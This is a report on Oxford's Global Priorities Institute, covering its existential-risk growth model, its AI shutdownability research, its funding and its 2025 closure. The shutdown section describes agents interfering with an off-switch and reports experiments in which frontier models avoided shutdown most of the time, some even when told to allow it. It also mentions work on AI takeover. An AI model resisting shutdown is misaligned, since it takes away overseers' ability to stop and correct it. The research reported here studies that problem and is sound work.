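Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) also centers on willingness to pay for safety. They argue that richer societies will pay more for it, so faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run even if new technology is dangerous.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume | Grows 2% a year |
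| *x* | Share of that maximum they do consume, with the rest given up for safety | Chosen by a planner |
| *δ* | Annual rate of existential catastrophe | About 0.1% today |
| *α* | How strongly technology raises the risk | 1 |
| *β* | How strongly a lower *x* reduces the risk | 2 |
| *γ* | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |

The risk is *δ* = *kA*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *k* is a constant. With the values in the table, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter.

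Faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe even without any safety policy. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of surviving that stage is about 90% if it lasts 50 years and about 95% if it lasts 25. Staying there forever would make catastrophe certain. But if later stages never become safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so the argument works only if there is some reason to expect the risk to fall.

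In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner lets people consume everything while they are poor, and existential risk rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and their future is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, in what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is greater than 1, which means that doubling consumption must cut the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

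Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The annual risk grows by 2% a year until about 2050, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year. In the model, humanity has about a 65% chance of survival from today onward. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the annual risk would rise from 0.10% to about 0.12%. But the world would also skip ten years of danger, so the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small, and the inputs are partly chosen for illustration.

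The model offers an economic reason to believe in the "time of perils", which Thorstad thought had little support. It also depends on several strong assumptions:

- **The planner balances consumption and safety well.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from this.
- **All technologies speed up together.** If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and only dangerous technology accelerates, the chance of survival can fall to zero. Someone who wants to speed up AI alone therefore gets little support from the main result.
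- **The danger comes from having a technology.** If it comes from inventing the technology, faster growth may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, and stopping completely is safest.

A commenter on the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. The objection is serious because in the model the only reason to accept risk is to consume more.

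Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper in December 2025. They now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is more cautious than the earlier claim that acceleration typically lowers the risk, because it allows that growth could be too fast.

### AI agents that do not resist shutdown

Thornley also worked on a technical problem in AI safety. An AI agent with almost any goal might learn that it can achieve more if nobody switches it off. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's 2024 theorem shows why this is difficult. It assumes that the agent:

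- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
- has transitive preferences, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better;
- does not care about shifts in probability between outcomes it considers equally good;
- plans by predicting what it will choose at later steps;
- cares about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

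Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after one. For example, suppose the agent can collect ten coins if it keeps running and none if it stops. If the chance of a press is 50% when it does nothing and 10% when it interferes, it expects five coins from doing nothing and nine from interfering.

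Thornley's solution is an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run. It prefers four coins to three within a short run, but has no preference between either of these and five coins in a long run. Its preferences are incomplete, because it does not rank every pair of options. If it instead considered three coins in a short run exactly as good as five in a long one, it would prefer four coins in the short run to five in the long one, and would have a reason to bring the short run about.

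Thornley and four co-authors pursued the idea in "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice", and Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended it in 2026. As Thorstad describes the later experiments, the agents move around a small grid and collect coins for a limited number of steps. A button on the grid gives them more time. The training reward falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random.

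Cullen and colleagues give each agent two scores. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between run lengths. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both, although a coin-collecting game is very different from the work of an AI system in a company.

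Thorstad objects that the agents incur a high "safety tax". Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins if it presses the button to get five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average about 50, and its Usefulness score would still be perfect. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be tolerable in practice because it arises when an agent could extend its own run, and a person could make that decision instead.

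Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be difficult when it matters most. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes would care about defying it, which violates the last assumption in the list. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with the button, but Thorstad replies that this training is needed only if they would otherwise ignore urgent warnings of catastrophe.

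Experiments have produced evidence for both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of it therefore looks like confusion about instructions, though an operator in an emergency may not have time to word a request perfectly.

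Thornley has continued this work since GPI closed. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley is a corresponding author, presents a way to turn recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests. The researchers insert a shutdown request into a task, and the agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that the task took priority.

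### Digital minds and the singularity

Thornley's proposal treats an agent's lack of interest in its own survival as a safety feature. Research on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally, complicates this. GPI's philosophers asked whether safety measures could harm such systems or violate their rights, and how a democracy could include minds that copy themselves easily, since each copy might claim a vote. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad wrote about conflicts between making AI safe and treating it ethically. Saad and the psychologist Lucius Caviola worked on scenarios for the arrival and spread of digital minds and surveyed experts for forecasts in 2025.

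Other GPI philosophers examined the arguments for AI risk. In "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment", Bales analyses what it would mean for AI to gain power and humans to lose it, and leaves the likelihood mainly to empirical research. Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. AI already helps to improve AI by doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but the dispute is also about how far and how fast this can go.

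### Which papers the grants can take credit for

The Global Priorities Institute's closing list of publications includes outside authors from its working-paper series as well as staff and research affiliates. The institute marked only the staff and affiliates, so counting everything on the list would exaggerate what its own staff produced.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones is listed as a GPI affiliate. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* examines how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024. Jones's affiliation alone does not show that GPI paid for the research or that he would not have done it anyway.

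The growth paper is harder to classify. Aschenbrenner posted the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, while a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The 2024 version acknowledges support from that institute, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. GPI marks Trammell as an affiliate, although the paper lists GPI as Trammell's institution and Trammell helped write the 2020 agenda. GPI puts no mark by Aschenbrenner's name, but the December 2024 version lists GPI as one of Aschenbrenner's two affiliations.

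The cost-benefit paper by Shulman and Thornley has a GPI author, but it lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy therefore had a connection to the research beyond its grants to GPI, which makes the paper weaker evidence of what the institute achieved independently.

Of the 34 papers on AI and digital minds, 32 have at least one author whom GPI marks as staff. The exceptions are Jones's paper and the survey by Trammell and Korinek. A staff author may have done only a small part of the work. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", for example, has ten authors, one of whom was on GPI's staff. Staff authors are much rarer in GPI's economics of population and welfare, where only one of the seven papers on the list has one.

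## The wider research network and the closure in July 2025

GPI's second aim was to get academics at other universities to work on its questions, which few were studying when it opened. It also trained students who might become academics.

### Papers, workshops and trainees

The Global Priorities Institute published detailed figures for 2018–19, its first full academic year, and for 2020–21, when the pandemic had moved its events online.

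| | 2018–19 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| New working papers by GPI researchers | 13 | 7 |
| Papers accepted for publication | Not stated | 2 |
| Working papers by outside authors | Not stated | 8 |
| Workshops | 3 | 3 |
| Early-career researchers on the summer programme | 14 | 26 |
| Senior visitors | 10 | 8 |

The number of working papers fell by almost half while the staff grew, but two years are too few to show a trend. The first 13 papers were the start of a new series, and in 2020–21 GPI's researchers also had seven papers newly under review at leading journals.

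In 2020–21 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) counted 61 economists and 118 philosophers from elsewhere at its three workshops, and 48 of them presented research. Attending an online workshop takes little commitment, so the senior visitors' later work is better evidence of interest. Five of the eight visitors were collaborating with GPI researchers or pursuing their own projects that fitted its agenda very closely. GPI also said that several of the eight outside papers came fairly directly from contact with the institute. Outside authors had agreed to write 29 of the 33 chapters then planned for *Essays on Longtermism*.

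The network's researchers were mostly junior and mostly male. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, smaller workshops gave preference to experienced researchers because the field was "heavily skewed towards the junior end". GPI also set targets for women's participation in its outreach that were somewhat higher than women's share of the two disciplines, and it met most of them in 2020–21.

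Before it closed, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) held 20 academic workshops and two memorial lecture series, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. It also ran a summer fellowship and a predoctoral programme in economics, which gave graduates research experience before a doctorate. GPI lists 14 placements for the programme's alumni: two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics, and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan business school, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich.

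Those are excellent destinations, but GPI did not say how many people took part in the programme, so nobody can work out a success rate. The list also doesn't show whether the alumni still study global priorities. Students good enough for GPI might have reached Stanford or MIT without it.

GPI called the number of papers published a "crude" indicator because the count does not reflect a paper's quality, its importance to GPI's mission, its citations or its influence on philanthropy. In 2021 staff began designing better measures, but they suspended the project when the research manager resigned. GPI planned to resume it after hiring a successor. The closing page contains none of these measures.

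The publication list on that page shows that the network developed differently in philosophy and economics, the two main disciplines. Under the headings on future generations, decision theory and political philosophy, 57 of the 73 papers have an author on GPI's staff. In normative economics and the economics of population, only four of the 19 do, and another 13 of the 19 have an affiliate as an author but no one on the staff. GPI therefore did most of its philosophy itself, while its economics came largely from people employed at other universities. GPI may have interested outside economists in these subjects, or it may have recruited affiliates who already worked on them.

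### From the last award to the closure

Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. The economist Eva Vivalt took over in 2023, on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wanted GPI to do more empirical research, build a wider network of economists, offer more mentoring, and explore what it could add on psychology and AI. Vivalt's earlier work had found that the results of aid programmes vary widely from place to place, and Vivalt expected results to be even harder to predict in fields with less evidence.

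Open Philanthropy made its last listed award to GPI that October. Its Open Philanthropy grants database still showed no later one in November 2025.

When GPI published its new research agendas in November 2024, one reader asked how it could broaden its work on what looked like a shrinking budget. The reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had listed an award roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023 and then none for a year. GPI had also not run its Global Priorities Fellowship for doctoral students in 2024, and the reader had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

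Vivalt replied that funding was "not as free as it was previously", which suggested "some recalibration", but called the reader's picture misleading. Vivalt said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that its grants could pay for work many years ahead, and that its published dates did not match when GPI applied for or received money. According to Vivalt, GPI had skipped the fellowship mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time and because a few of the best participants accounted for most of the benefit. A less frequent, more selective programme could keep most of that benefit, and the saving was a side effect. The reader accepted the correction and apologised.

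Vivalt did not address the point about postdoctoral hiring, and had said at the outset that the reply would not correct every inaccuracy. The reply also included the news that Vivalt had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director.

GPI closed about eight months later, at the end of July 2025. Its closing page describes the institute's history but gives no reason for the decision. No one from the university, Open Philanthropy or GPI's former staff appears to have explained it publicly, so any account of the cause is an inference.

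### Possible causes

A shortage of money is the most obvious possible reason for the closure. Vivalt's reply means that GPI's budget can't be inferred from the award dates, but Vivalt also conceded that money had become tighter. GPI had other backers, but a funder that had provided so much of its income would have been hard to replace. The money left in the Effective Ventures fund a month before the closure would not have supported an institute of GPI's size for long, and the university's accounts for GPI are not public.

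The June 2021 award had a four-year term, so it ended within weeks of the closure. The timing fits the idea that GPI ran out of money, but it fits other explanations just as well. GPI could have timed an already planned closure to match the end of the grant, or the dates could be a coincidence.

Open Philanthropy was also reducing its own research on priorities. In about mid-2025 it wound down a team that worked on cause prioritisation within global catastrophic risks. The team's last leader said that programme staff knew their fields better than the team did, and that senior managers did not think the team was answering their most important strategic questions. The decision makes it more plausible that Open Philanthropy had become less interested in funding this kind of research, although GPI's philosophy was much more abstract than the team's work, and the decision does not show that Open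 Philanthropy refused GPI a grant.

The loss of two directors in about two years may also have contributed to the closure. GPI does not seem to have appointed a permanent successor to Vivalt, and an institute with an acting director is badly placed to ask for a large multi-year grant. But GPI's uncertain future could also have made the post hard to fill, since few senior academics would apply to lead an institute in that position. Vivalt gave personal reasons for leaving and had a post in Toronto to return to, so the resignation is weak evidence that the institute was already in trouble.

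Vivalt's reply also suggests a more cheerful explanation for the closure, which is that GPI's field may no longer have needed a central institute. Vivalt expected most of GPI's influence to come from outside Oxford in the long run, because professors are spread across many universities and postdoctoral researchers eventually become professors elsewhere. GPI's economics and psychology teams were only "stubs", and the new agendas were written mainly for outsiders. The publication list supports what Vivalt said about economics. But Vivalt was describing a strategy for an institute that would keep holding workshops and supporting its network, not a plan to shut it down.

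GPI most likely closed because of the first two causes together, a shortage of new money and the lack of a permanent director to raise it. This is a judgement based on timing and circumstance, and a statement by the university or the funder could show it to be wrong.

### Why the Future of Humanity Institute is a poor guide

Oxford had closed another institute in the same field, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), 15 months earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, as GPI did. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. It said the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

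*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes years of friction between FHI and the faculty. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and charities without going through the university's procedures. FHI staff invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it had once taken to get a small grant into their account. The university complained about staff who used Gmail and travelled without risk assessments. One former FHI researcher wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

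Money was not FHI's main problem. For instance, donors offered to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, but FHI could not get through the bureaucracy needed to accept the grant and hire software engineers. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which staff said was badly received.

In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email from 1996, for which he had apologised. It concluded that he was not a racist, and later told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. According to Bostrom, the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Its public statement mentioned only a routine review of how to organise research. Ough's account relies heavily on former FHI staff, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university answered detailed questions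 with the same statement. The account appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy helps to fund.

GPI had a different relationship with the faculty than FHI did. Ough describes GPI as a comparable institute that survived the same bureaucracy and was "more academically legible" than FHI. A former assistant director of FHI told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. GPI's staff regularly published in prestigious journals.

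GPI also kept hiring during FHI's freeze. According to GPI, three philosophers joined between August 2021 and January 2022, and it later recruited psychologists. The faculty therefore did not apply the same restrictions to both institutes, at least in those years. It could have become less willing to host GPI later, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Where the people and the work went

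GPI's closing page lists the universities that its predoctoral alumni went to, but not where its staff went. Hilary Greaves is still in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and, according to her home page, has recently been thinking about AI and about whether every plausible moral theory needs something close to a theory of the good. David Thorstad had already left in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, according to its page on him. Thornley has continued to work on AI agents that accept shutdown.

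The workshops have continued since the institute closed. PhilEvents advertised the 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research for 23–24 June 2026 at the university, with two organisers from Oxford. Of the 23 listed speakers, 18 were from outside Oxford, including three from the London School of Economics and one each from Vanderbilt and Eleos AI Research. The topics were transformative AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and how much the long-term future should affect present decisions.

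This supports Vivalt's view that the research could continue outside GPI, at least in philosophy. But the organisers described the talks as philosophical, whereas GPI's workshops had brought philosophers and economists together. It is less clear whether the economists still have a regular meeting of their own. GPI left its research agendas online, along with a mailing list for news of any future project that continues its mission.

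### Whether donors should pay for this research

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued around 2020 that global priorities research deserved more money. Two of the charity's trustees worked at GPI, which Todd acknowledged as a possible bias.

Todd argued that because the effective altruism community was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, research that improved its choices even slightly could be valuable. If research made $300 million of annual spending 1% more effective, for example, it would be worth $3 million a year, about as much as one of Open Philanthropy's awards to GPI. Todd thought Trammell's work on when philanthropists should spend their money might have this kind of effect. Careful papers such as Greaves and MacAskill's could also help longtermism get serious consideration in universities and reveal its flaws.

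Todd added that funding for AI safety had grown a lot over the previous few years and funding for global priorities research had not, so an extra donation to the latter might go further. But economists were still hard to attract, few people could contribute, and some observers had seen no argument in the past couple of years that changed the field. Todd also warned that Open Philanthropy did not usually want to cover a grantee's whole budget, and that relying on a single funder was risky. GPI was then trying to raise about £1 million more.

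In November 2024 a past donor to GPI explained why they had decided to give to work on AI policy instead. They had supported the institute partly to avoid deciding between causes themselves, in effect paying GPI's researchers to do it. The donor still saw a good case for the research, but thought there was a 70% chance that reducing existential risk was the higher priority.

The donor reasoned that people might be unable to align AI fully with human values until they solved some basic problems in ethics, but that if they failed to align it, they might die out before solving them. The donor thought those problems were so complex that researchers had almost no chance of solving them before AI reached human level, however much money they had. But the donor also thought that if people first built a mostly friendly AI, they might be able to work out the rest afterwards.

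Todd and the donor disagree partly about how much time is left. One of Todd's reasons for favouring the research was a lower confidence that advanced AI would arrive very soon, but AI has since progressed so quickly that this reason is now far weaker. The multiplier argument is still stronger, because research can improve a donor's choices without settling the foundations of ethics. For instance, a convincing answer to Thorstad's question about how long any reduction in risk would last could change how much the donor should give to AI policy now.
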